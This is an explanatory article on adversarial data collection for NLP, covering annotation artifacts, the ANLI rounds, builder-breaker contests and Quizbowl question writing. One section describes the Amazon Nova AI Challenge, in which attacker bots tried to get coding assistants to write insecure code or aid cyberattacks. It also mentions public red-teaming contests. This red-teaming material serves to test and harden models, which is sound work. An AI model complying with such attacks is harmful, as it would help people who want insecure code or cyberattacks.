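# Human-in-the-loop adversarial data collection: training models on examples people write to fool them

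## What is adversarial data collection with human writers?

Adversarial data collection is a way of building datasets for machine learning. People write inputs they hope a particular model will answer wrongly, other people check whether it did, and researchers use the confirmed examples to test models or to train the next one. Nearly all of the early work comes from natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2013 proposal to collect reading-comprehension questions this way, but research only picked up towards the end of that decade.

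The writer is the person who composes an example, and the target model is the model the writer tries to fool. The verifier is a second person who checks the example. A round is one cycle of writing, verifying and retraining. Standard collection is the same writing task without a model to fool.

### The tasks and their scores

Many target models are classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, as a spam filter sorts email into spam and not spam. Researchers usually make a classifier by fine-tuning a language model, which means taking a model already trained on a large body of general text and training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples. For example, they can turn BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, into a spam filter by fine-tuning it on a few thousand emails that people have sorted.

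Natural language inference (NLI) is the classification task that comes up most. The model receives a text (the premise or context) and a statement (the hypothesis), and has to decide whether the text entails the statement, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), in which the caption "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport".

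In extractive question answering, a model answers a question by marking a span of a given passage. The standard dataset is SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). One of its passages explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and the correct answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the span "gravity".

Answer spans get two scores. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words: if P is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that the model found, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model marks "monsoon trough". Exact match gives zero. Both scores ignore articles, so P is 2/2, R is 2/4, and F1 comes to 0.67. (For classifiers, F1 combines precision and recall over whole examples: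 how many of the emails that the filter flagged were spam, and how much of the spam it flagged.)

Whether a model counts as fooled depends on how its answers are scored. Kaushik and colleagues counted an answer as wrong only if its F1 score fell below 40%, so a writer would have got no credit for the monsoon question.

### Why put a model in front of the writer?

Both SNLI and SQuAD were made through crowdwork, small paid jobs that many people do online. SQuAD workers earned $9 an hour and spent about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions. For SNLI, about 2,500 workers produced 570,000 pairs. Each worker saw a photo caption without the photo and wrote one statement that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies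 are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as examples.

The labels were mostly sound. When Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label a tenth of the pairs, at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases. The problem was how people had written the sentences. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. If the hypotheses gave no clues to their labels, the classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34% of the time. It was right 67% of the time. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a later corpus with texts from many genres, it was right about 53% of the time, against a baseline of 35%.

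Patterns like these are artifacts, which let a model predict the label without the skill that the test is supposed to measure. To find them, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))], which is high when a word appears with a label more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" and "never" were associated with contradiction, clauses of cause or purpose with neutral, and vague words such as "animal" and "outdoors" with entailment. Some of these patterns may come from the instructions, since the two-dogs example contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause. Length also helped predict the label, because workers often made an entailed sentence by deleting words from the premise.

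Models that also saw the premise seemed to rely on the same cues. The best of three that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93% on the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 73% on the rest. The gap doesn't prove that the model used these cues, because some pairs are easy for good reasons, such as when the hypothesis replaces "dog" with "animal".

Out-of-distribution tests, which draw their examples from a different source than the training data, give a cleaner check. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) built one from sentence templates. A model could do well on MNLI by assuming that a text entails any statement made up of its own words, because MNLI's training set contains 2,158 examples that fit this rule and only 261 that break it. The test includes pairs such as "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge",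 where the rule gives the wrong answer. Four models with high MNLI scores mostly got under 10% of such pairs right, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The problem persists in current models, though its meaning has changed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from MNLI examples. Systems that answer directly, without reasoning first, still kept 36–72% of their above-chance accuracy. Memorised test items are unlikely to explain this, since the models showed the same pattern on newly written items in MNLI's style. The same language models scored 93–98% on intact new items written without the familiar cues. They can therefore draw the inference, but an MNLI score cannot show whether they did.

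Models can also do well on partial inputs outside NLI. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on the answer options alone, without the question or image, got 51% on MMMU Pro, a visual benchmark with ten options per question. Such scores don't necessarily mean that a model relies on surface cues. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that saw only the options and found more legitimate strategies than that. Having a language model write the examples doesn't obviously help either, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) documents hypothesis-only artifacts in machine-written NLI data as well.

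Discarding easy examples after collection can create new artifacts. If a researcher deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mainly in the other two classes and becomes a clue to those instead. Among other remedies, Gururangan and colleagues suggested a system that flags overused tricks while people are still writing. Adversarial collection takes this further by having people write against a live model. If a sentence gives its label away, a model that has learned the giveaway will probably answer correctly, and the writer has to try something else. Better still, a writer who notices that the model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction can write an entailed sentence containing "not".

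### One round, step by step

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, a dataset called ANLI that grew over three rounds. One item from the third round shows the procedure.

The writer received a context, which was a news item about a goose that ran onto a rugby field during play, tussled with a player, and left under escort while the crowd chanted its name. The interface also set a target label, in this case entailment, worded more plainly as "definitely correct".

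**Writing.** The writer composed a hypothesis to fit: "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field."

**Feedback.** The target model returned a probability for each label, which the writer could see. Its prediction was neutral, so the writer had succeeded, and went on to say why. A crowd that chants a name must believe it knows the name; perhaps the word "believe" had made the statement look ambiguous to the system. (That last part is a guess about the model's workings, and nobody tested it.)

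If the model had answered correctly, the writer would have written a new hypothesis for the same context and label. The limit was five tries in the first round and ten in later ones.

**Verification.** Two verifiers judged the goose pair, and both chose entailment. If either verifier disagreed with the writer, a third judged the pair. For example, one writer meant "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" to contradict a passage on melee weapons. The first two verifiers split between contradiction and neutral, and the third agreed with the writer. If the disagreement persisted, the researchers dropped the example.

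The development and test sets contained only examples that the target model got wrong and verifiers had confirmed. The training set also included examples that the model had answered correctly, which no verifier had checked. Some writers' examples appeared only in the test set, so that a model could not score better on them by learning those writers' habits of phrasing.

**Retraining.** The researchers trained a new model on the fresh examples together with older data, and it became the next target.

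Adversarial data collection includes a verification step because a writer who mislabels a sentence will "fool" even a perfect model, and a bonus for fooling the model rewards that mistake. The fooling rate, the share of written examples that the target model gets wrong, therefore depends on whether it is measured before or after verification. In ANLI's first round it was 30% before and 18% after. Other projects have used different checks. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, kept an example if three verifiers all agreed or, failing that, if four out of five did. Kaushik and colleagues checked about a fifth of their questions and threw out all of a writer's work if too many of that writer's checked questions were bad.

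Some projects use a dynamic target, retraining the model after each round, as in ANLI. Others use a static target, keeping the same model throughout, which is simpler but lets a writer who has found one weakness keep using it.

### Neighbouring methods

"Adversarial" more often refers to attacks by a program, which searches for a small change to an existing input that flips the model's answer. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, sort these attacks by the size of the unit they alter. Some swap or delete characters, some replace important words with synonyms until the label changes, and others add or rewrite whole sentences. Such attacks take little effort, but they are valid only if the change leaves the correct answer the same. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial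 Examples in Text Classification*, used human ratings to analyse four word-substitution attacks and concluded that 96–99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning. If the meaning has changed, the model's new answer may not be a mistake. Human writers aren't limited to small edits of an existing sentence, and the verifier is there to catch this kind of false success.

Adversarial filtering involves no new writing. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) analyses an algorithm called AFLite. It trains many simple classifiers on random parts of an existing dataset, counts how often they predict each held-out example correctly, and removes the most predictable ones. The resulting dataset is harder but limited to examples from the original.

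Active learning also uses a model to direct human effort. The model selects items from an unlabelled pool and a person labels them, as Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*. In the projects they surveyed, the usual rule was to pick the items the model was least certain about. Under that rule, there is no reason to select an item the model gets confidently wrong, but for an adversarial writer such an item is as useful as any other the model gets wrong.

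### Harder tests and better training data

Researchers can use the examples to evaluate models or to train them. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) wanted their web platform of the same name to serve both purposes. They hoped for a "virtuous cycle" in which each stronger model leads people to write harder examples. Wallace and colleagues note that adversarial collection had spread mainly as a way to build evaluation sets, but they were interested in training.

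The target model's own score shows very little about how hard a test is, because a test made up entirely of one model's errors gives that model zero by construction. It is more informative to check whether other models struggle too and whether the old shortcuts still work. ANLI contains far fewer of these shortcuts than MNLI, though some remain. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that a hypothesis-only classifier reached 54% on MNLI but only 42–43% on ANLI, where chance is 33%. When they removed the nouns, the systems that answer directly kept just 14–29% of their above-chance accuracy on ANLI. The one model that reasoned before answering held up about equally well on both datasets, though they ran it on only 400 items per task.

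None of this shows that the same examples make good training data. Writers trying to beat a model may use odd phrasing or rely on a few tricks, a worry that Wallace and colleagues raise themselves. Such examples can still make a useful test if their labels are right, but a model trained on them could get better at the tricks while getting no better, or even worse, at the questions people ordinarily ask. A higher score on a later adversarial test would not rule this out, since the gain might come from familiarity with how such writers write.

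Judging how well adversarial data works for training requires comparing it with data collected the standard way. Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions with or without a model to fool, using the same passages and base pay, then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group. The test data matter as much as the training data. Wallace and colleagues wrote about a thousand natural language inference (NLI) examples for their test set, with help from other researchers in the field and no model in the loop.

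## What did the first contests between builders and breakers show?

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) described a game that paid people to find a classifier's mistakes, some years before language researchers took up adversarial collection. The classifier flagged web pages containing hate speech so that advertisers could avoid them. Fewer than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech. If the classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, someone checking a random sample has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier missed, and will see about 1,000 false alarms along the way. Active learning would tend to miss errors the classifier makes with confidence.

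The researchers therefore asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork marketplace, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent per five pages, plus up to 50 cents for each error that trusted judges confirmed. At first, workers waited minutes or hours for results, so the researchers began showing the classifier's label immediately. Workers then submitted mostly harmless pages that the classifier labeled hateful, because those were easier to find, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers split the task by type of error and made the bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

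The hate-speech classifier mislabeled 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly over its confidence levels. For the adult-content classifier, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless. Workers could see the classifier's label before submitting a page, though, so these rates don't show how many pages they had to look through.

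Attenberg and colleagues also trained a new model to distinguish the two types of error. It did well on errors that were not in its training data, which suggests that the workers had found systematic gaps and not just oddities. The researchers left open whether retraining the original classifier on these errors would help. They warned that overloading a training set with a model's worst mistakes can do harm, much as outliers distort a fitted line.

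### Build it, break it

The contest format came from software security. Ruef, Hicks and colleagues ran three contests in 2015 with 116 teams, described in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016). Builders had about two weeks to write a program to a specification, such as secure software for a bank and its cash machine. Breakers then looked for flaws in other teams' programs, and builders repaired their own. A security flaw was worth four times as many points as an ordinary bug. Breakers who found the same flaw split the points, so they had a reason to look for flaws that others would miss.

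Judging took little work because the organisers had a reference program. If a breaker's test case worked on the reference program and failed on the target, the bug was real. In the largest contest, 68 teams submitted 24,796 test cases, of which the system rejected 15,314 automatically. One full-time organiser and two part-time judges ran the contest.

When Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) adapted the contest to language in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, they had to work around the lack of a reference program for English. The contest's web page, *Build It Break It, The Language Edition*, traces the idea to a 2016 panel where the researcher Chris Dyer said he could construct an example that would make any linguistically naive model fail, and most of the panel agreed.

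One task was sentiment analysis, in which a system had to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The other was a form of semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom), in which a system answered a question about a verb by marking a span of the sentence. Given a sentence about the team UCD winning a final "by beating St Vincents" and the question "Who beat someone?", the system should mark "UCD". A breaker might change the phrase to "when they beat St Vincents", hoping that the system would mark "they".

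Breakers could change only a few words in a sentence from a supplied set, and they submitted both versions with their own labels. The pair "broke" a system if the system labeled exactly one of the two correctly. Small edits were meant to make the cause of each failure identifiable. If a system handles "I love this movie!" but not "I'm mad for this movie!", the word "mad" probably caused the failure. Breakers could not try their sentences on a live model, but they saw the systems' predictions on a separate set of sentences. The schedule allowed a week for writing.

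A breaker's score was the average, over all N systems, of the system's ordinary accuracy times the share of the breaker's pairs that broke it:

score(j) = (1/N) Σᵢ accuracy(i) × broken(i, j) / pairs(j)

Breakers scored higher for breaking a good system than a poor one. Builders got one score for their system's average F1 over all the sentences and another for the share of pairs that broke it.

Few teams took part. For the sentiment task, two outside entrants submitted three systems, the organisers chose three more, and four teams acted as breakers. The role-labelling task attracted one breaker team and no outside builders, so Ettinger and colleagues discussed only the sentiment results. Of the six sentiment systems, two classified a sentence by its words and short word sequences, three were convolutional networks (which scan a sentence for informative local patterns), and one was a recursive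 network that combined the meanings of words and phrases following the sentence's grammatical structure. Some of the breakers' edits show where these systems differed.

| Edit | Correct label | Systems that broke |
|---|---|---|
| "emotional power" to "emotional pain" | stays positive | both word-sequence models |
| "unnerving" to "hilarious" | negative to positive | one word-sequence model, two convolutional networks, the recursive network |
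| "fresh new work" to "dull new work" | positive to negative | both word-sequence models, two convolutional networks |
| "a little too willing" to "just willing enough" | negative to positive | all six |

The first edit worked as expected, since "pain" is usually negative and the word-sequence models had little other information to use. But on most successful pairs the systems tended to fail together, and each failed on 24–29% of all pairs. The two breaker teams that chose their edits on linguistic grounds, from Utrecht and Ohio State, scored 31 and 29. A Melbourne team that generated edits by program, with some human checking, scored 19, and a company that picked 100 pairs from a neural network's output scored 7.

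Under the breaking measure, a system that gets both sentences in a pair wrong still survives the pair. The recursive network did this on the "emotional pain" pair. It had the worst F1 of the six systems (0.46), but almost the same share of broken pairs as the system with the best F1 (0.53).

The organisers found some of the breakers' labels questionable and recommended that outsiders check at least the disputed ones. Some edits were too large to count as minimal. The organisers also suggested allowing more time, letting breakers write both sentences from scratch, and accepting anonymous entries, since people may be reluctant to submit a system for others to break.

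Nobody retrained a system on the breakers' examples. The rules required builders to run their systems "as is" on the new sentences, and the contest had no "fix it" phase. Researchers working on offensive language later restored that phase. The contest can therefore show where the 2017 systems failed, but not whether training on the breakers' examples would have improved them.

### Competing to teach a model

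Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Dungeon*, did train models on what their contestants wrote. Their method, Mechanical Turker Descent, rewards workers for examples a model can learn from, whereas Beat the Machine paid them for finding a model's errors. Each worker taught a dragon in a text adventure game to follow commands. The worker played out up to four actions, such as going to the forest and giving a ring to a troll, then wrote the command that should produce them.

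Each of five rounds had 30 workers and went as follows. The researchers trained a separate model for each worker, on that worker's examples plus a shared pool from earlier rounds. They tested each model on the other workers' examples and a shared test set, posted the scores on a leaderboard, and paid bonuses to the top entries. Then they added everyone's examples to the shared data for the next round. In symbols, worker i's score was

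Sᵢ = [m Σⱼ Acc(Mᵢ, Dⱼ) + t Acc(Mᵢ, T)] / [(N − 1)m + t]

where Mᵢ is the worker's model, Dⱼ the examples of each other worker j, m the size of the smallest worker's set, and T the shared test set, with t examples. Easy examples taught a worker's own model nothing and raised rivals' scores. Impossibly hard ones might trip up rivals but were useless for training, so the best policy was to write examples just beyond what the model could do. While writing, workers also learned whether the previous round's model already got an example right.

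For comparison, the researchers spent the same total on new workers who wrote examples for a flat fee. A model trained on the competitors' data reached 41.8% accuracy, against 33.4% for one trained on the flat-fee data. Yang and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the method removed, and the results suggest that model feedback accounted for only a small part of the gap. Accuracy fell to 40.2% when they capped the number of examples, as in the flat-fee group, and to 38.6% when they also removed the model feedback. The remaining gap of about five points must come from the leaderboard and bonuses or from differences between the groups of workers.

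The gain also depended heavily on the test, and most of the headline improvement was on examples like those in the competitors' data. Most of the sources for the main test set were competitive rounds. When the researchers used separate test sets, the capped version of the competitors' data beat the flat-fee data by 7.5 points on competitors' examples, 2.9 points on workers' descriptions of randomly generated actions, and only 1.7 points on flat-fee examples.

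### Trivia writers who could see the model's clues

In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) recruited people who already wrote difficult questions as a hobby for Quizbowl, an American academic quiz. Each question is a paragraph of clues that runs from obscure to easy, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. Computers were good at Quizbowl partly because some clues give the answer away to anyone with a large enough memory. For example, "martensite" appeared only in questions about steel.

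As an author typed, the interface showed the target model's top five guesses and highlighted the words that most influenced its answer. For a neural model, the researchers estimated a word's importance as (∂f/∂v) · v, where f is the model's score for its answer and v is the list of numbers that represents the word. This approximates how much the score would fall without the word. In one example, an author writing about Brahms mentions Karl Ferdinand Pohl, a name that appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, and the model answers correctly. When the author replaces the name with a description of Pohl's job as an archivist in Vienna, the model guesses Chopin.

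In two rounds, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 aimed at a system that looked up matching text and 406 at a neural network. To check that the questions were fair, the researchers had experienced players answer 60 of them mixed with 60 from a national school championship. The players got 90% of the adversarial questions right and 84% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance, and they answered the adversarial ones earlier. Computers did much worse on the adversarial questions. The accuracy of a neural model that no writer had targeted fell from 54% to 32% on the first round's questions. A stronger system, which had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, lost 300–30 to a comparable team on adversarial ones.

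Questions written against the lookup system also fooled the neural models, but questions written against the neural network had little effect on the lookup system. An unfamiliar clue could stop the neural network from recognising a clue it otherwise would have, while the lookup system mostly ignored unfamiliar clues. The model that question writers target can therefore affect how widely useful their questions are. Wallace and colleagues used the questions as a test set, so this study also doesn't show what effect they would have as training data.

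### Ten universities and no human attackers

The largest recent contest of this type replaced the human breakers with programs. Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* that having people attack the models can be too expensive at scale. Five university teams built coding assistants from the same Amazon language model, and five others built bots that tried to get the assistants to write insecure code or help with cyberattacks. In each of three tournaments, every bot had 200 conversations of up to five prompts each with every assistant. A code-analysis tool looked for insecure code, and where it found none, three security experts judged whether the assistant had complied with a malicious request.

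The scoring blocked two ways to cheat. The organisers multiplied an attacker's success rate by a measure of how varied its successful attacks were, so that repeating one trick scored less. They multiplied a defender's success rate by (utility/100)⁴, where utility measured how well the assistant still handled legitimate requests. One first-round defender resisted 87% of attacks but scored only 27 because its utility was 75.

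Defenders could train on the conversations from earlier tournaments, and Sahai and colleagues report that the defenders became resistant to attacks similar to the ones they had seen. The overall figures don't show how much the training helped, because attackers were improving at the same time and shifting their efforts towards insecure code. The five defenders' average success rate went from 69% to 67% to 73%. Conversations in which an assistant helped with a malicious request fell from 587 to 178 out of 5,000, but those with insecure code rose from 967 to 1,378 and then fell to 1,039.

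Rankings also swung between tournaments. The organisers attributed this to successful attackers giving defenders more examples to train on, which made the attackers' methods less effective next time and gave teams a reason to hold back their best attacks. They suggested holding tournaments more often. In the final, eight expert judges also attacked the assistants by hand. Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* names a team from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign as the winning defender and one from Purdue University as the winning attacker.

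The organisers applied some of these lessons in the 2026 edition. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists six tournament rounds from March to August and a final in September. Under Amazon's rules, the assistants must modify whole web applications, which the red teams' bots then try to exploit. Red teams also build simulated ordinary users to test whether the assistants remain useful, a job the 2025 organisers struggled to keep up with themselves.

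### What contests add to paid crowdwork

Contests can attract people with skills that are hard to find among workers paid by the task. The Quizbowl writers knew their subjects well enough to replace a familiar clue with an obscure but fair one, and several said the interface was most useful for exposing clues they had not realised were stock. In the security contests, breakers who had also built a qualifying program were significantly more likely to find a security flaw. Breakers in the language contest could explain why they expected an edit to work. The organisers could then run the same edits on six systems.

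It's much harder to collect a large number of examples. The 1,213 Quizbowl questions make a respectable test, but the crowdsourced SNLI corpus is more than 400 times as large. Volunteers may also ignore a task, as they did with semantic roles. Organizers can pay participants more. Amazon offered each 2026 team $250,000 in sponsorship, with a further $700,000 in prizes, according to its *Call for Proposals*. People also still compete as attackers. In a 2022 shared task, teams tried to fool a question answering model. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest for attacking AI models with $300,000 in prize money, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

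Even when the attackers are automated, someone still has to judge the results. The Nova organisers limited the number of scored conversations partly because expert judging took time and money. When attackers complained that 200 conversations were too few to learn a defender's weaknesses, the organisers added another 200 that nobody had to score.

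## How do repeated rounds of writing and retraining work?

Most of the early contests ended once people had found a model's errors. With ANLI, Nie and colleagues retrained the target model and had writers look for its remaining weaknesses. Meta AI (2020), where most of the researchers worked, announced that this approach "makes this task impossible to saturate", meaning that models would never score so high that the test stopped being informative. That is true, at best, of the procedure, since the three published test sets don't change and models can saturate them like any other test.

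### What changed between rounds

Writers and verifiers followed the steps of the goose example in every round, but the researchers changed the target model, the contexts and the number of tries.

| | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | one BERT model | several RoBERTa models | several RoBERTa models |
| Target's training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round one | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds one and two |
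| Contexts | 2,100 from Wikipedia | 2,700 from Wikipedia | 6,000, of which 1,000 from Wikipedia |
| Tries per context | up to 5 | up to 10 | up to 10 |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development and test examples | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | 1,200 each |
| Verified fooling rate | 18.2% | 8.0% | 8.6% |

The Wikipedia passages in round one were 250–600 characters long, much longer than the photo captions in SNLI. Nie and colleagues expected longer contexts to lead to harder examples.

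For round two, the researchers switched to RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer and on more text. They fine-tuned it on the older datasets, the examples from round one, and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence. Instead of using a single model again, they trained several copies of RoBERTa with different random seeds. The seed fixes the random choices made during training, so each copy turned out slightly different. Each time a writer submitted a hypothesis, a randomly chosen copy answered. With only one copy, writers could have found a quirk and kept exploiting it.

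Most of the errors that writers found in round two were shared by more than one trained copy of the model. A RoBERTa model with the same training data as the targets got only 19% of that round's test set right, well below the 33% expected from guessing. It should have scored much higher if each error had been peculiar to one copy.

For round three, the researchers added the round-two examples to the target model's training data. To test how the models performed on unfamiliar kinds of text, they took most of the contexts from new sources: news, fiction, how-to guides, transcripts of trials and presidential debates, and an older NLI dataset.

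### Did the models become harder to fool?

The verified fooling rate more than halved between rounds one and two, then rose slightly. Verifiers upheld about 60% of the writers' apparent successes in round one but only about half in the later rounds, so without verification the later models would have looked about twice as easy to fool as they were.

Nie and colleagues propose the rate as a measure of how good the model is. A lower rate means a better model, "assuming constant annotator quality and context-difficulty", but neither was constant in ANLI.

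In round three, the verified rate was 6.9% on Wikipedia passages, which implies about 9% on everything else. The overall rise from 8.0% to 8.6% therefore came from the new kinds of text and doesn't mean that the model had got worse.

How often a model is fooled also depends on who writes the examples. In their twenty-round study, Wallace and colleagues kept one target model fixed and used the same ten passages throughout, but its fooling rate still went up and down because some people were better at fooling it than others. The rate for a second target, which they retrained after every round, went down over time. Nie and colleagues had no fixed target for comparison, and they raised the pay as the rounds got harder, which may have changed who took part or how hard they tried.

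The drop from 18.2% to 8.0% is especially hard to interpret. The round-two target had been trained on the round-one examples, but it was also a stronger model with an extra dataset, and writers no longer faced the same copy on every try. The higher limit on tries could also lower the rate by itself. Suppose each try has a 50% chance of fooling the model on half of the contexts and no chance on the other half. With a limit of five, writers make about two tries on each easy context and five on each impossible one, and 14% of their examples fool the model. With a limit of ten, they make ten tries on each impossible context, and the rate falls to 8% with the same model.

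The closest thing to a fair comparison is between the Wikipedia passages of rounds two and three, which used the same type of model and the same limit on tries. The rate fell from 8.0% to 6.9%, which is consistent with a modest benefit from another round of training, but the writers may have differed between rounds.

### What did writers try in each round?

If retraining fixes a weakness, writers should need to look for a different one. Nie and colleagues checked this by having linguists label 500 development examples from each round with the kinds of inference each example required. An example could have several labels.

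| Inference required | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and ages | 38% | 32% | 10% |
| Pronouns and names | 13% | 20% | 18% |
| Negation, conjunction, comparison, cause and effect | 18% | 21% | 27% |
| Word meanings, such as synonyms and antonyms | 13% | 21% | 27% |
| Wordplay, rearranged sentences, implied meanings | 22% | 20% | 27% |
| Outside facts and plausibility | 53% | 59% | 63% |

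One round-two context describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The writer's hypothesis was "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old", with entailment as the label. The model predicted contradiction. To get it right, a reader has to notice that the title refers to two films, do two subtractions, and know that the year is 2019. The label depends on that year and has been out of date since 2020. A round-three writer fooled the model with less effort. The context was a news report about a biker who collided with a lamppost, and the hypothesis was "The Lamppost was stationary." The report doesn't mention this, so a reader has to infer it from knowing that lampposts don't usually move.

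The share of numerical examples fell steeply in round three, which can be explained by a change in the source texts. Round three used far less Wikipedia, whose articles tend to open with dates. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2022), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, labelled all 3,200 development examples and found that 41%, 39% and 20% of them required numerical reasoning in rounds one, two and three. (Nie and colleagues give 10% for round three in their table and 17% in their text.) Across the dataset, 40% of the examples based on Wikipedia required numerical reasoning, compared with 3.5% of those based on fiction. From these figures, about 40% of the Wikipedia examples in round three must have been numerical, almost the same share as in round one. There is no sign that writers gave up on numbers because numerical examples no longer fooled the retrained model.

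The same doubt applies to the other trends. For example, the category that Williams and colleagues call "basic", which includes word meanings, negation and comparisons, grew from 31% to 50% over the three rounds, but it was also much more common for news contexts (55%) than for Wikipedia ones (37%).

### What did training on the examples achieve?

Nie and colleagues first trained RoBERTa on the older datasets alone, then added the data from each round one at a time. The table shows its accuracy on each test set, where random guessing would score 33%.

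| Training data | Round one | Round two | Round three | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MNLI and FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| plus round one | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| plus rounds one and two | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| plus all three rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

After training on data from all three rounds, RoBERTa gained 20–25 points on each ANLI test, with no meaningful loss on SNLI or MNLI. BERT lost about a point on MNLI. Because ANLI is small compared with the older datasets, Nie and colleagues repeated its examples during training, as they explain in the notes to their published code.

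Most of the gain on each test came from training on examples from the same round. Adding the round-one data did not improve RoBERTa's scores on rounds two and three, but these tests are not entirely fair to RoBERTa. They consist of errors made by RoBERTa models, and the 19.3 and 20.4 in the table belong to models trained on the same data as the targets. BERT gives a fairer comparison, since it was not a target after round one. Adding the round-one examples raised BERT's score on round two from 28.9 to 32.6, and adding the round-two examples raised its score on round three from 29.3 to 33.4. Both gains were small and only brought BERT up to the level of guessing. Adding the round-three examples raised its score on round three to 46.1.

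More training data usually helps, so the researchers also tested ANLI without increasing the total. They replaced part of SNLI and MNLI with ANLI's 163,000 examples. RoBERTa's accuracy on the development sets rose from 48.0% to 73.3% for round one, from 24.8% to 42.4% for round two, and from 31.1% to 40.5% for round three. Its accuracy on SNLI and MNLI changed by no more than 0.1 points. A second comparison with a smaller total gave similar results.

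Nie and colleagues concluded that adversarial data is more "data-efficient" than data collected normally. This is clearly true on ANLI's own tests. On the ordinary tests, ANLI examples were about as useful as the examples they replaced, which is respectable given how different the texts are. But the comparison can't show that having a model to fool made the difference, because ANLI also has longer contexts than SNLI and MNLI, and different sources and writers. A model might do better on the ANLI tests simply because it was trained on long Wikipedia passages. To isolate the effect of the target model, the researchers would have needed examples written for the same contexts without a model to fool, which Kaushik and colleagues later collected for question answering.

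Nie and colleagues also used stress tests that other groups had built to expose known weaknesses of NLI models. Adding ANLI to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62% to 81%, and on antonyms by four or five points. The numerical gain is plausible because writers had produced many numerical examples, and it is better evidence that the model learned something about numbers than the changing mix of examples is. The researchers also describe ANLI as particularly useful for negation and for sentence pairs that share many words, but RoBERTa's scores on those tests changed by less than a point.

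ANLI's training set mixes examples verified to have fooled the target model with unchecked attempts that failed to fool it. When the researchers compared equal amounts of each, the examples that fooled the model made much better training data. In the later rounds, models trained only on failed attempts did no better than guessing.

This could be because verifiers had checked the labels of only the errors. It could also be because the target got some of the other examples right by using a shortcut. A new model trained on those examples may learn the same shortcut, which will then fail on a test made up of the target's errors. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

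Most of ANLI's training examples are not verified model errors, which makes them the less useful kind. The fooling rates imply about 16,000 verified errors across the three rounds, and 6,400 of those went into the development and test sets. That leaves about 10,000 in a training set of 163,000, or roughly 6%.

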